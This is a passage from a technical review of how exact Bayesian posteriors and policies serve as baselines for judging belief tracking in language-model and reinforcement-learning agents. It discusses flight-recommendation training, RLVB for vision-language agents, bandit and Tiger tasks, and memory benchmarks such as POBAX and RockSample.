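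The gain in accuracy does not show how close the models came to correct inference. On flights, the trained Gemma is wrong 24% of the time and the Bayesian assistant 19%, so most of Gemma's error rate reflects missing information that no inference could supply. In web shopping, the trained Gemma is wrong 27% of the time, and without a Bayesian baseline nobody knows how much of that is avoidable. As a substitute, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on web shopping itself, and these models were 81% to 84% accurate. Gemma could therefore gain at least 11 points, and a better learner might gain more.

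The gain also need not come from better updating over several rounds, because about two thirds of each model's improvement over its original version was already present after the first round. The rest is better evidence of updating. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma gained 14 points between the first and fifth rounds, compared with 8 before teaching, and Qwen gained 10, compared with 1.

The Bayesian assistant can still run with real people, but its model of the user is wrong. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights, and only about 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences. With these users, the models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses outperformed the assistant itself. Gemma trained this way also outperformed it with simulated users who made errors in 10% to 60% of their choices.

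The paper presents this as an advantage of language models over symbolic ones, but the assistant's assumptions did not suit these users. It assumes that users never choose by mistake, so one careless choice permanently eliminates the true profile. If a user in the two-profile example picked Flight 3, both likelihoods would be zero and Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Allowing a 5% chance of mistakenly picking each of the other two flights fixes this. Picking Flight 3 would then leave the belief at 0.50, and picking Flight 1 would raise the belief in A to 0.95 instead of 1. The paper's comparison does not include the proper baseline for human users, which would be an assistant with a realistic error rate and a prior that reflected how many people prefer cheap flights.

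## Objects behind a small window: checking when vision-language agents stop looking

In the flight task, the user revealed a preferred flight after every recommendation, so the assistant never had to decide whether it had seen enough. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language agents, which take both pictures and text as input and do have to make that decision. At every turn, the agent either gathers more evidence or gives a final answer, which ends the episode. The researchers found that such agents often answer while their own stated belief still lists several possibilities. They then trained the agents with a reward computed from the exact posterior, a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB).

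### Two cups left

In the cups task, an agent has to find a named object, such as a red cylinder, under one of four cups. It can lift one cup at a time. Suppose it finds a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. The red cylinder must then be under cup 2 or cup 4, each with probability 0.50.

The simulator computes this posterior by listing every place where the target could be. The observations in these tasks are deterministic and the target never moves, so applying Bayes' rule only requires removing the places that are inconsistent with an observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, as with the profiles of the simulated travellers. The list can still be long, since a 6×6 MineSweeper board with six mines has 1,947,792 possible arrangements.

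Before each action, the agent writes down its belief, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". Sin and colleagues compare this belief with the set of answers that the evidence still allows. If only cups 2 and 4 remain possible, "cups 2, 4" is exact, "cup 4" is too narrow because it rules out cup 2, and "all" is too wide because it includes cups that the agent has already checked. The stated belief contains no probabilities, so it can express the full posterior only when the remaining answers are equally likely.

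### A teacher that looks a few steps ahead

The reward comes from a program, called the teacher, that has access to the exact posterior and assigns a value to every possible action. The value of an answer is the logarithm of its probability of being right, after a small discount for the time taken. On the cups task, the teacher values lifting a cup by applying the Bellman equation, but it looks only two steps ahead. It uses other limited searches on tasks with more actions.

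With cups 2 and 4 left, guessing has a value of ln 0.50, or −0.693. Lifting either cup settles the matter, so the agent can answer correctly one step later. Each step multiplies the final reward by 0.98, so lifting has a value of ln 0.98, or −0.020. (This assumes that the agent interprets what it sees correctly.)

The teacher turns the values into probabilities of acting. It divides the difference of −0.673 by a temperature of 0.1, which gives −6.73, and applies the logistic function:

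P(answer now) = 1 / (1 + e⁶·⁷³) ≈ 0.0012

The teacher divides this probability equally between the two cups, so it would name cup 4 with probability 0.0006. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the action the agent chose. Naming cup 4 scores ln 0.0006, or about −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 scores almost exactly 0.

At each history, the agent generates 32 alternative turns. Training makes the turns that score above average more likely and the others less likely. All the alternatives follow the same evidence, so luck in the rest of the episode cannot affect the comparison. The reward depends only on the action, but the update changes the probability of the whole turn, including the stated belief.

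The penalty for a wasted step is usually about 0.2, compared with more than 7 for guessing between two cups. According to the main text, the penalty for an extra step is just as small once the evidence has settled the answer. In the appendix, however, the teacher's probability of answering is 1 at that point, which would give any further step the lowest possible score, −200. These descriptions contradict each other, but the trained agents often make one more check before answering, which fits the main text better.

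This teacher maximizes the average logarithm of the chance of being right, so it is cautious and not quite Bayes-optimal. Suppose one action guarantees a 50% chance of a correct answer, and another is equally likely to lead to certainty or to a 10% chance. The second action gives a better chance on average, 55%, but its average logarithm is lower (−1.15 versus −0.69), so the teacher chooses the first. The teacher also requires more evidence when the agent has often failed to name the most probable answer in the past.

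### Scoring against the posterior and against the truth

A simulator also has the right answer, so it could score each turn against that answer instead. The table compares the two standards on the cups example.

| Stated belief | Action | Score from the posterior | Share of stated possibilities that are true | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 2, 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/2 | Comes later |
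| Cups 2, 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

In *Agent-BRACE*, the system that replaces a Bayes filter with a trained language model, the belief model attaches one of seven certainty words, from "confirmed" to "unknown", to each claim about a text adventure game. Another language model judges the claims against the game's true state. A true claim gets full credit, or half if the certainty word is badly wrong, and a false claim gets none, however cautiously it is worded. The half credit, which Sin and colleagues leave out of their description of the method, offers only limited protection against lucky guesses. The judge is not given the history, so it cannot reliably detect confident claims that had no support.

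Scoring answers against the truth is noisy but not always misleading. Under the final reward, a guess between two cups earns 0.50 on average, while lifting a cup first and then answering correctly earns nearly 1. With enough episodes, an agent trained on final reward should learn to lift. Scoring against the posterior removes the luck from each score, so the agent can learn to lift from far fewer examples, as with the Bayesian assistant's guesses in the flight task.

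For stated beliefs, the scoring rule matters as well as the standard. Listing both cups always scores one half, because half of the stated possibilities are true. Naming one cup scores 1 or 0, which also averages one half, so the agent has no reason to prefer the honest statement. Penalizing the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth would reward honesty even without the posterior. Giving cup 4 a probability of 50% would always bring a penalty of 0.25, while claiming certainty would bring a penalty of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.50.

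The results of *Agent-BRACE* leave the value of its judge unclear. With the larger of two models, the agent's average success rate over three kinds of game was 79.3%, compared with 74.0% for an agent that learned to choose actions directly from reward. Removing the judge's two rewards lowered the average to 75.3%. It lowered the success rate by 16 points on one kind of game and by 9 on another, but raised it by 13 on the third.

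The paper also reports that the stated beliefs became better calibrated during an episode, with the average squared error falling from 0.40 to 0.28. Both errors are above the 0.25 that an agent would get by assigning 50% to everything, although the paper describes them as below it. Part of the error comes from converting words into numbers. The calculation treats "unknown" as a probability near 0, but an agent that calls a claim unknown is not saying that it is false, and in the early steps the judge found 68% of the claims with that label to be true. Without an exact posterior, one cannot tell how uncertain the agent should have been.

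### Training on table-top games, testing on new worlds

Sin and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3.5-4B, and tested them on three benchmarks:

- HiddenGames has seven tasks: MineSweeper, three grid games and three table-top tasks, which are cups, lamps (which button lights which lamp) and blocks (which block slides farther). The agents trained on these tasks and took the test on 756 new games.
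- Pro-Worlds, a new benchmark, has 15 visual puzzles, such as identifying the emotion on a face. The picture covers a grid of up to 10 × 10 squares, but the agent sees only one square at a time through a small window. It can move the window up to 35 times before choosing among eight answers, or ten in one of the puzzles. The exact posterior covers every picture consistent with the squares seen so far. No agent trained on these puzzles.
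- RoboQuest has ten tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing. Nobody can enumerate its possible states, so there is no exact posterior. The evidence counts as sufficient when the agent has met every requirement on a checklist for the task. The agents did not train on this benchmark either.

In the other two benchmarks, evidence is sufficient when the posterior probability of the most likely answer is at least 0.95.

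Some comparison agents learned from the final reward, using either PPO or GRPO, which compares whole episodes with one another. Another learned to imitate the teacher's actions in games that the teacher won. The closest comparison agent uses the *Agent-BRACE* method within a single model. A judge scores the agent's stated claims against the truth, and its actions receive a final reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

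| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Untrained, with a stated belief | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Imitation of the teacher | 28.4 | 17.1 | 38.4 |
| Final reward, PPO | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| Final reward, GRPO | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Final reward and a judge of claims | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| Score from the posterior (RLVB) | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
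| Teacher with the exact posterior | 97.5 | 100.0 | – |

Sin and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1% over the untrained models. This is a difference in percentage points, from 25.6% to 42.7%, and the relative gain is about two thirds. Part of it comes from the format, because the untrained models already gained 3.8 points when they wrote down a belief before acting. Compared with that version, training adds 13.3 points.

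RLVB beat the agent with the judge in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B on RoboQuest, where the agent with the judge scored 57.1% and RLVB scored 54.0%. For the same model, RLVB used 74 hours of GPU time and the agent with the judge used 120.

The models learned little from the final reward, partly because many groups of episodes provided no training signal. When every episode in a GRPO group fails, all of them earn the same reward, so the update can't favour one over another. After 50 updates, this still happened in 19% to 53% of groups, depending on the model. With RLVB, about 2% of groups had no signal for two models and 14% for the third.

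On HiddenGames, most of the improvement came from two of the seven tasks. Accuracy rose from 7.4% to 58.4% on lamps and from 35.0% to 69.8% on cups. It hardly changed on Sokoban or the key-finding game, and on MineSweeper it fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. On the table-top tasks, every valid step rules out the same share of the possibilities, so an agent that takes random steps and stops at the right time can win every game. These tasks test whether an agent interprets the pictures correctly and stops at the right time, but not whether it can plan a search.

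### Evidence when the agent answers

The trained agents answered with sufficient evidence much more often than the untrained ones. In the next table, HiddenGames covers the five tasks that end with an answer, and RoboQuest covers the eight tasks with countable requirements.

| Benchmark | Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before and after training | Correct among these after training | Gain from having more evidence | Gain at the same level of evidence |
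|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% → 51% | 66% | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% → 12% | 74% | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
| RoboQuest | 36% → 74% | 90% | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

The last two columns split the change in accuracy into two parts. If f(e) is the share of episodes that an agent answers at evidence level e, and a(e) is its accuracy at that level, then its overall accuracy is

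Σₑ f(e) · a(e).

The first part of the gain comes from changes in f and the second from changes in a, with the other quantity held at the average of its values before and after training. Suppose an agent has sufficient evidence when it answers in 10% of episodes, and is right in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Its accuracy is 18%. After training, it has sufficient evidence in half of its episodes, and is right in 80% of those and still 10% of the rest, so its accuracy is 45%. The gain of 27 points consists of 30 points from having sufficient evidence more often and a loss of 3 points from interpreting it less well.

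Sin and colleagues compared answers within the same game, since answers with more evidence might be more accurate simply because they come from easier games. On HiddenGames, 72% of answers with sufficient evidence were correct, compared with 12% of the others, so game difficulty cannot explain the difference.

The negative numbers reflect a failure that an accuracy score alone would not show. An agent that keeps looking has more pictures to combine, and the two Qwen3-VL models combined them badly. On the table-top tasks, when one step gave enough evidence to settle the answer and the trained agents named a single answer, they were right at least 93% of the time. After four or more steps, the Qwen3-VL models were right only 36% to 39% of the time. The share of all episodes that ended in a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% before training to 10–15% after it.

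On Pro-Worlds, the trained agents' main problem was the search. The teacher solves a puzzle in 14.7 moves on average, while the agents used 29 to 34 of their 35 moves. Only about one in twenty of the agents' moves added any evidence, and most of their answers still came too early. At the end of a play, the exact posterior gave the right answer an average probability of 38% to 42%. An agent that interpreted the same pictures perfectly would therefore have been right at least that often, while the trained agents were right about 30% of the time.

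Training did not make individual steps more informative on any benchmark. The reward does little to encourage better ones, because a useless step lowers it only slightly. On Qwen3.5-4B, Sin and colleagues tried a stricter version that rejected most useless steps. The share of steps that added evidence rose from 21% to 28% on HiddenGames but did not rise on Pro-Worlds. Only the gain in accuracy on RoboQuest was statistically significant.

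### Stated beliefs and the decision to answer

The trained agents might have gathered more evidence because they became better at judging what remained possible. Comparing their stated beliefs with the exact posterior tests this directly. In the following table, the figures before training come from the untrained model with a stated belief. The first two columns give the share of stated beliefs that are exact. The "same situations" are combinations of game and number of remaining answers that both agents reached, with at least two answers still possible. The last column gives the share of turns on which the agent answered anyway, among those where the evidence was insufficient and the agent itself listed several answers.

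| Tasks and model | Exact, all turns | Exact, same situations | Answered despite listing several possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top, Qwen3.5-4B | 75% → 76% | 78% → 84% | 7.9% → 0.1% |
| Table-top, Qwen3-VL-4B | 48% → 60% | 46% → 85% | 67.9% → 0.6% |
| Table-top, Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% → 54% | 49% → 78% | 29.2% → 0.1% |
| Key-finding and MineSweeper, Qwen3.5-4B | 22% → 52% | 30% → 34% | 15.7% → 0.1% |
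| Key-finding and MineSweeper, Qwen3-VL-4B | 46% → 35% | 36% → 45% | 28.9% → 1.3% |
| Key-finding and MineSweeper, Qwen3-VL-8B | 44% → 42% | 50% → 60% | 21.3% → 0.1% |
| Pro-Worlds, Qwen3.5-4B | 82% → 75% | 74% → 75% | 3.2% → 0.9% |
| Pro-Worlds, Qwen3-VL-4B | 77% → 69% | 69% → 75% | 8.5% → 2.0% |
| Pro-Worlds, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76% → 71% | 66% → 78% | 7.5% → 2.2% |

Across all turns, the stated beliefs became more exact in some rows and less exact in others. The values in the last column fell in every row, from a range of 3–68% to 0.1–2.2%. On Pro-Worlds, nearly all the remaining cases occurred after the agent had used its 35 moves and could only answer. Sin and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the agents to act on what they already believed.

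The middle column qualifies this conclusion. In the same situations, the stated beliefs were more exact after training in all nine rows, and much more so for the Qwen3-VL models on the table-top tasks. The average over all turns hides this improvement because trained agents continue into later situations that untrained agents rarely reach, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Training therefore improved the stated beliefs as well as the link between belief and action, at least early in a game.

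Sin and colleagues estimated the relative size of the two effects by combining one agent's stated beliefs with the other agent's rate of answering after each kind of belief. They attributed 53% to 83% of the fall in early answers on the table-top tasks to acting on the belief, and nearly all of it on Pro-Worlds. But this calculation also counts any general reluctance to answer as acting on the belief, and the trained agents did become more reluctant. In the key-finding game and MineSweeper, the untrained models answered on 70% to 72% of the turns on which they listed a single possibility without sufficient evidence. After training, Qwen3.5-4B answered on 33% of such turns, and the other two models on less than 10%.

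The table-top tasks give better evidence for the link, because reluctance alone cannot explain the pattern there. When the trained agents listed a single answer, they gave a final answer about equally often whether the evidence was insufficient (78.5%) or sufficient (78.6%). When they listed several answers even though the evidence was sufficient, they gave a final answer only 25% to 37% of the time. Their decisions therefore followed their stated belief much more closely than the exact one.

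This is still a correlation. The agent reasons before it writes either the belief or the action, so the same reasoning could produce both. An experimenter could test the link by changing the written belief from "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" just before the agent acts and checking whether it then answers, much as Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the activations of the flight models.

Rewarding the stated belief directly did not help. When Sin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B only on how well its stated belief matched the posterior, its accuracy on HiddenGames was 24.6%, almost the same as before training, and its accuracy on RoboQuest fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Adding this reward to the score for actions raised the share of HiddenGames turns with an exact stated belief from 39% to 57%, but accuracy hardly changed. The agent also came to rely too heavily on its stated beliefs. When it listed one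 answer although the evidence allowed several, it answered on 95% of turns, compared with 44% without the extra reward. Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap in the flight task, where training Gemma to state the user's preferences did much less for its recommendations.

A simple reminder did not solve the problem either. The test software rejects an agent's first answer once and asks it to check whether the evidence is sufficient. This improved the untrained models by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest, but changed their accuracy by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks. On the table-top tasks, the models usually repeated their first answer.

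### Misread pictures and other limits

The posterior is exact for an observer who interprets every picture correctly, but these agents misread some. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of its pictures in the two-cup example. It lifts cup 2 and sees nothing. The simulator assigns probability 1 to cup 4, but an agent that knew its own error rate should assign only 0.90, which is below the threshold for sufficient evidence. Lifting cup 4 and seeing the cylinder would raise this to about 0.99 if the errors are independent. Some of the stated beliefs that Sin and colleagues count as too wide may therefore be reasonable.

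The trained agents sometimes made this kind of check. When Qwen3-VL-4B had listed a single cup and kept looking, it lifted that cup in 46 of 48 cases. Across the table-top tasks, however, its extra steps rarely corrected a mistake. After a wrong statement, it gave the same wrong answer in its next statement 66% of the time, so its errors were far from independent.

RLVB also works poorly when no further evidence is available. An agent that can learn nothing more should give its best guess, but the trained agents often kept going until the episode ended. They left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, up from 7% before training, and almost all of these were in MineSweeper. In 44 of Qwen3-VL-4B's 81 unanswered MineSweeper games, the last ten turns produced no new evidence.

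The agents received all their earlier actions and observations at every turn, including every picture they had seen on Pro-Worlds. The experiments therefore do not test whether an agent can maintain a belief from memory, as the recurrent networks in the mazes had to.

Like any exact filter, this training method needs a known model and a set of possible answers that a computer can enumerate. Exact updating becomes impractical when the possible conclusions are open-ended, so in *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) store only the candidates that observations have supported, each with an approximate probability. The gains on RoboQuest suggest that an agent can apply what it learned from exact posteriors to tasks that lack them. But Sin and colleagues used the text version of that benchmark, so the results provide little evidence about interpreting pictures.

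None of the three models has more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may already stop at better times. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points across three training runs of Qwen3.5-4B with slightly different settings. That is more than some of the differences between methods but much less than the average gain. The paper appeared on 25 November 2026, and it seems not to have been independently replicated by early December.

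## Tasks small enough to solve and hard enough to separate agents

In the experiments so far, the hidden state has ranged from which side a tiger is on to which of nearly two million MineSweeper boards is in play. The table's middle columns show which exact standards are available for each case, and the last column covers only agents that the experimenters compared on the same task.

| Tasks | Hidden states | Exact belief | Exact policy | Main measure besides return | Did agents differ in return or accuracy? |
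|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins and bandits, Mikulik and colleagues | Continuous, with a belief of 2 to 4 numbers | Yes | For bandits, Gittins indices, not exact over 20 steps | Simulation in both directions | Hardly, among trained recurrent networks |
| T-mazes, Lambrechts and colleagues | 102 or 202 | Yes | Yes | Mutual information | Yes, between cell types |
| Mountain hikes, Lambrechts and colleagues | Continuous | Particle filter | No | Mutual information | Yes, between cell types |
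| Conditioning, Hennig and colleagues | 25 in two of three tasks | Nearly, in those two | No actions to choose | Linear decoding | No return to compare |
| Tones, Schwarcz and colleagues | Safe or unsafe, plus a continuous θ | Approximate | Approximate | Linear decoding | Random networks fell far short |
| Bandits, Tiger and cart, Kuo and colleagues | 2 to 10, or continuous | Yes | Exact or nearly | Simulation in both directions | In 2 of 10 settings |
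| Hallway and RockSample, Nguyen and colleagues | 57 to 807 | Yes | No, approximate planner | None | Yes |
| Odd–Even, Gupta and colleagues | 50 | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, from 0.22 to 0.87 |
| Tiger with GPT-4o, Chattopadhayay and Halder | 2 | Yes | Yes | None | Probably, with wide margins |
| Flights, Qiu and colleagues | 624 | Nearly | Nearly | Accuracy of stated beliefs | Yes, from 37% to 76% for one model |
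| Hidden objects, Sin and colleagues | 4 to 1.9 million or more | Yes | No, limited look-ahead | Evidence at the time of answering | Yes |

Returns differed least where researchers trained recurrent networks at length on a single task with a very small belief state. Agents differed a lot in Odd–Even and the flight task, even though a good standard for judging their actions exists. That standard takes almost no compute in these two tasks because the agent's actions don't affect what it learns.

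### From two arms to ten

Exact planning for a bandit with payoffs of 1 or 0 means finding the best arm for every combination of successes and failures that can arise. With k arms there are 2k counts. Together with the number of pulls still to come, they add up to T, the length of the episode. The number of possible combinations is therefore

C(T + 2k, 2k) = (T + 2k)! / [T! · (2k)!].

Two arms and 20 steps give 10,626 combinations. (Leaving out the 1,771 that arise only after the last pull gives the 8,855 mentioned earlier.)

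| Arms | Possible counts over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 10,626 |
| 3 | 230,230 |
| 5 | 30,045,015 |
| 10 | about 138 billion |
| 20 | about 4.2 million billion |

Adding arms is a bigger problem than lengthening episodes. Two arms over 100 steps have only 4.6 million combinations of success and failure counts. For ten arms over just 20 steps, storing one eight-byte value per combination would take about 1.1 terabytes. A large computer could manage that, but 20 arms would need too much storage.

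These figures overstate the work if all the arms have the same prior. Swapping two such arms doesn't change the planning problem, so the planner needs only one entry for all arrangements that differ only in the order of the arms. Ten interchangeable arms over 20 steps have fewer than 1.4 million distinct combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle. Giving the arms identical priors therefore lets an experimenter compute an exact policy for a larger bandit.

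The belief stays small throughout, since 20 counts describe ten arms exactly. This depends on the conjugate priors. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent does not know the rewards and transitions of its environment, both planning and tracking the belief are usually intractable.

### What keeps a larger task exact

The most useful exception is a task whose hidden state splits into independent parts. In RockSample, a rover knows its position but not which rocks are good. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on versions with 15 and 20 rocks. Twenty rocks have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of good and bad, but each sensor reading concerns only one rock, so the rocks stay independent and 20 probabilities represent the whole belief.

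The rover can't choose a policy for each rock separately, because driving to one rock takes time and changes the distance to all the others. Gittins indices work for bandits because pulling one arm leaves the other arms unchanged.

Independence is also easy to lose. Solinas and colleagues give the example of two cells, each of which may hold an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and under another, either both are or neither is. Each cell has probability 0.50 of being occupied under both beliefs. But an action that works only if both cells are occupied never succeeds under the first belief and succeeds half the time under the second. An exact filter has to track the joint combinations here, and their number doubles with each additional cell.

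A hidden state that never changes also makes a task easier to solve, because the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Twenty growls lead to at most 21 beliefs if the tiger stays put, but to as many as 1,048,576 if it can move. The dynamic version is still solvable because each belief is a single number, which a fine grid can cover.

With deterministic observations, a filter only has to cross out candidates, so it can handle long lists of them, such as the MineSweeper boards. But the evidence in such tasks never conflicts, so they cannot test how an agent weighs a doubtful reading against earlier ones.

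### The argument from size

These limits suggest a pessimistic argument about exact baselines:

1. To say how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible, an experimenter needs the Bayes-optimal policy.
2. Only small tasks allow an experimenter to compute that policy.
3. On a small task, every competent agent reaches the optimum, so return cannot separate agents.
4. An experimenter can therefore have a standard or a difference between agents, but not both.

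The third premise has some support. Trained networks matched the Bayesian solution on all 14 of Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, and one of the 2020 referees asked why anyone would have expected otherwise. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise consider most classic planning problems too small to challenge modern networks, and name Tiger as the best-known of them.

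The first premise is slightly too strong, because an upper bound on the best return is often enough. An optimal agent that is told the hidden state does at least as well as one that has to infer it, and its return is usually much easier to compute. If a trained agent's return is close to that bound, it must also be close to the Bayes-optimal return.

The third premise is the weakest point because it uses the number of hidden states as a measure of difficulty. Testing it requires knowing how much a good policy could gain on a given task.

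### Room for an advantage

The room for an advantage is the difference in return between a simple comparison agent and the Bayes-optimal policy. If it is close to zero, two agents can track the hidden state very differently and still get nearly the same return. The table below gives the room for an advantage in some tasks from earlier sections.

| Task | Simple comparison agent | Its return | Best return | Room, as a share of the best return |
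|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pulls, one arm always pays | Switches arms after a failure | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0% |
| Two arms with uniform priors, 20 pulls | Switches arms after a failure | 11.7 | below 13.3 | below 13% |
| T-maze, 50 steps | Guesses at the junction | 0.71 | 1.46 | 51% |
| Oracle bandit | Tries the arms one by one | 12.4 | 22.0 | 44% |
| Odd–Even | Repeats the last reading | 0.26 | 0.88 | 70% |

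In the second row, 13.3 is the undiscounted return of an agent that is told which arm is better. An agent that remembers only its last pull earns 88% of that, so a near-optimal return on this bandit is weak evidence of how well an agent tracks the counts.

The room for improvement depends on the comparison agent. In standard Tiger, an agent that has the exact belief but looks only one step ahead already plays the optimal long-run policy. Planning further ahead cannot improve its score, but better memory can greatly improve the score of an agent that forgets past observations. An experimenter should therefore choose a comparison agent that lacks the ability under test.

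### Small tasks that are hard

Noise makes a task harder without adding hidden states. Suppose an agent plays Tiger for a long time, without discounting, and opens a door whenever growls from one side lead by n. If a growl is accurate with probability q, and b is the belief in the more likely side at that lead, the agent listens on average

N = n · (2b − 1) / (2q − 1)

times before opening. Its average reward per step is then higher than that of an agent that always listens by

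(110b − 99) / (N + 1).

An agent without memory can do no better than always listen, so the last column of the next table shows the most an agent can gain from memory.

| Accuracy of a growl | Best lead to wait for | Average number of listens | Gain per step over always listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 2.7 | 2.08 |
| 70% | 5 | 12.1 | 0.72 |
| 55% | 18 | 171 | 0.05 |

The task has two hidden states in every row, but at 55% accuracy the agent has to combine about 171 growls to make one good decision. This is difficult for a recurrent network and hardly worth solving, because the gain is almost zero. Only moderate noise is therefore useful, and the experimenter should calculate the possible gain before training anything.

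A changing hidden state can also make a small task hard. The belief in Dynamic Tiger is a single probability, but the version with less accurate growls was one of the two settings that separated the agents in Kuo and colleagues' study. That result is uncertain for the reasons given earlier.

The oracle bandit, where an agent gives up reward for information, is a clearer counterexample. It has only ten hidden states, but the best policy earns 9.6 more than trying arms one by one. The task could also grow, and its best policy could still be derived exactly from the rules. With 100 possible targets, the same six pulls and an oracle whose reward is one hundredth of the target's number, the best return would still be about 22.0, while trying arms one by one would earn only 6.0, a gap of 16.0.

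Posteriors with several peaks can also be hard to track in very few dimensions. *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a fixed sensor measures its distance to a moving target. One reading places the target somewhere on a ring around the sensor, and the mean of the ring is its centre, where the target cannot be. The hidden state has only two coordinates, but a filter that represents the belief as a single bell curve had a mean log loss of 5.25, compared with −0.01 for the paper's learned filter. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) The difference means that the learned filter typically gave the true position about 190 times as much probability density.

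A small task can therefore be hard, and the third premise is false as a general claim. It is closer to the truth for small tasks in which the evidence is reliable, gathering information carries no penalty, and a few counts can summarize the belief.

### Testing whether a task rewards memory

For most tasks, nobody can compute how much memory could improve performance, so Tao and colleagues propose training agents and comparing them. They call a task memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state clearly outperforms one with less, when other factors are roughly equal. The less-informed agent has no memory and sees only the current observation. The better-informed agent receives either the full state or a record of its observations so far. If the less-informed agent does much worse, an agent that learns to remember could close at least part of the gap.

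They applied the test to a suite called POBAX, which includes a T-maze, two versions of RockSample, the game Battleship, mazes with a narrow field of view, and simulated robots. After tuning the settings for each task, they trained each agent 30 times. The gap between the two reference agents appeared on every task. Three learning methods with memory, two recurrent and one based on a transformer, scored between those two agents.

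Some popular tasks outside the suite failed the test. In masked control, the experimenter hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's joints. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks given part of the state often outperformed memoryless networks given all of it, as in the position-only versions of two robots, Ant and Walker. Because the memoryless networks had the full state, the recurrent architecture must have helped with something other than filling in missing information, so a good score on these tasks is poor evidence of memory. Wider networks also improved returns on the velocity-only Walker, so the effect of an ordinary training choice can easily be mistaken for better memory.

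Memory-improvability thus depends on the training set-up as well as the task, whereas the room for an advantage follows from the rules of the task and the comparison agent. The choice of upper reference also matters. In Tiger, an agent that knows where the tiger is earns 10 per step, 11 more than one that always listens. When listening is 55% accurate, the best use of memory earns only 0.05 more per step than always listening. Tiger would still count as memory-improvable in a test against the full state, even though memory barely helps. Tao and colleagues recognize that full observability often sets an unattainable ceiling, and for Battleship they use the average score of what they describe as an optimal belief policy.

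Their reference for RockSample has the opposite problem. Its supposedly perfect memory keeps only the latest reading of each rock. The sensor is accurate with probability

½ · (1 + 2^(−d/D)),

where d is the distance to the rock and D the greatest distance on the map. Suppose good and bad rocks are equally common, and the rover reads "good" from half the greatest distance, then "bad" from the full distance. The first reading is 85% reliable and the second 75%, so the rock is good with probability 0.66. The record contains only the "bad". An agent with a true memory could therefore beat this ceiling. The exact belief would be a better reference, and in this task it costs almost nothing to compute.

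### Ways out and what they cost

In large tasks with independent parts or deterministic observations, an experimenter can compute the exact belief even without an exact policy. But without that policy, the experimenter has no fixed standard for judging a return, as RockSample illustrates. The following returns come from Solinas and colleagues. Their planner, BETS, uses a learned representation of the belief. BetaZero also learns, but its networks receive the mean and standard deviation of a set of particles. The other two planners have no learned components.

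| Planner | 15 rocks | 20 rocks |
|---|---|---|
| BETS | 20.78 | 14.97 |
| BetaZero | 19.79 | 11.30 |
| AdaOPS | 21.45 | 10.77 |
| DESPOT | 19.45 | 0.28 |

The planners' scores are close with 15 rocks and far apart with 20, so the larger task separates them well. However, nobody knows how far 14.97 is from the optimum. AdaOPS and DESPOT also ran the larger task without their usual bounds on the value of a plan, because computing those bounds was infeasible, so poor belief tracking may not be the only cause of their drop in score.

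Solinas and colleagues attribute BetaZero's shortfall to its particles, which cover only a small fraction of the million combinations. Giving BetaZero's networks the 20 correct probabilities from the exact belief could test this explanation. If most of the 3.67-point gap disappeared, faulty beliefs would account for it, but if the gap remained, the cause would lie in the search or the training. The main comparison does not include a version of BetaZero with exact beliefs.

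Small tasks with a difficult structure keep both standards, but each one tests only a particular difficulty. An agent that succeeds on a bandit task with an oracle arm may still fail on a tiger problem in which the tiger moves. An experimenter therefore needs several such tasks to support a broad conclusion, and has to justify the choice of each.

Another option is to train agents with the exact baseline and test them on tasks that have none, as Qiu and colleagues did with web shopping and Sin and colleagues did with simulated kitchens. Nobody then knows how much avoidable error remains on the test tasks. Training on the posterior also makes it impossible to tell whether an agent would have learned to track beliefs from reward alone.

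Finally, an experimenter can use an approximate reference and check it against an exact one on small instances. Neural Bayesian Filtering shows the appeal and the main danger of this approach. The method stores the belief as a learned vector. At each step, one network generates fresh particles from the vector. The known environment model then moves the particles and weights them by the likelihood of the observation, and another network compresses the weighted set into the next vector. Because the particles are new at each step, they do not gradually collapse onto a few ancestors, as they can in an ordinary particle filter.

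Training requires only the true hidden state, which the simulator supplies. Solinas and colleagues prove that the average log loss against the true state is the sum of three terms:

log loss = entropy of the exact belief + information lost by the particles + error of the generating network.

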